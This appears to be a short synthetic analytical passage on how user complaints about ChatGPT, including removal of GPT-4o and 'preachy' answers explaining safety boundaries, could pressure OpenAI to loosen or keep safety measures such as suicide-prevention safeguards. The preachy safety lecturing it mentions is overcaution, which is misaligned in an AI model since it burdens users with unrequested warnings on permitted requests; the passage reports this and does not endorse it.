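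In the two cases where complaints most plausibly reduced protection, many users were right about the cause. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, and it later confirmed that at least one of the preachy answers came from an attempt to explain safety boundaries. Accurate complaints may therefore put more pressure on a company to reverse a safety fix than mistaken ones do, because they identify exactly what to undo. Users who wrongly blame cost cutting are more likely to ask for higher limits or a refund.

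Blaming safety measures for an unrelated fault is the more dangerous mistake. In September 2025, some users thought that suicide prevention measures had made ChatGPT less accurate. If OpenAI had relaxed those measures to fix factual errors, vulnerable people could have lost protection while the errors continued. Altman did promise to relax them a few weeks later, but he did so because ChatGPT had become less useful and enjoyable, and there is no evidence that complaints about factual errors influenced him.
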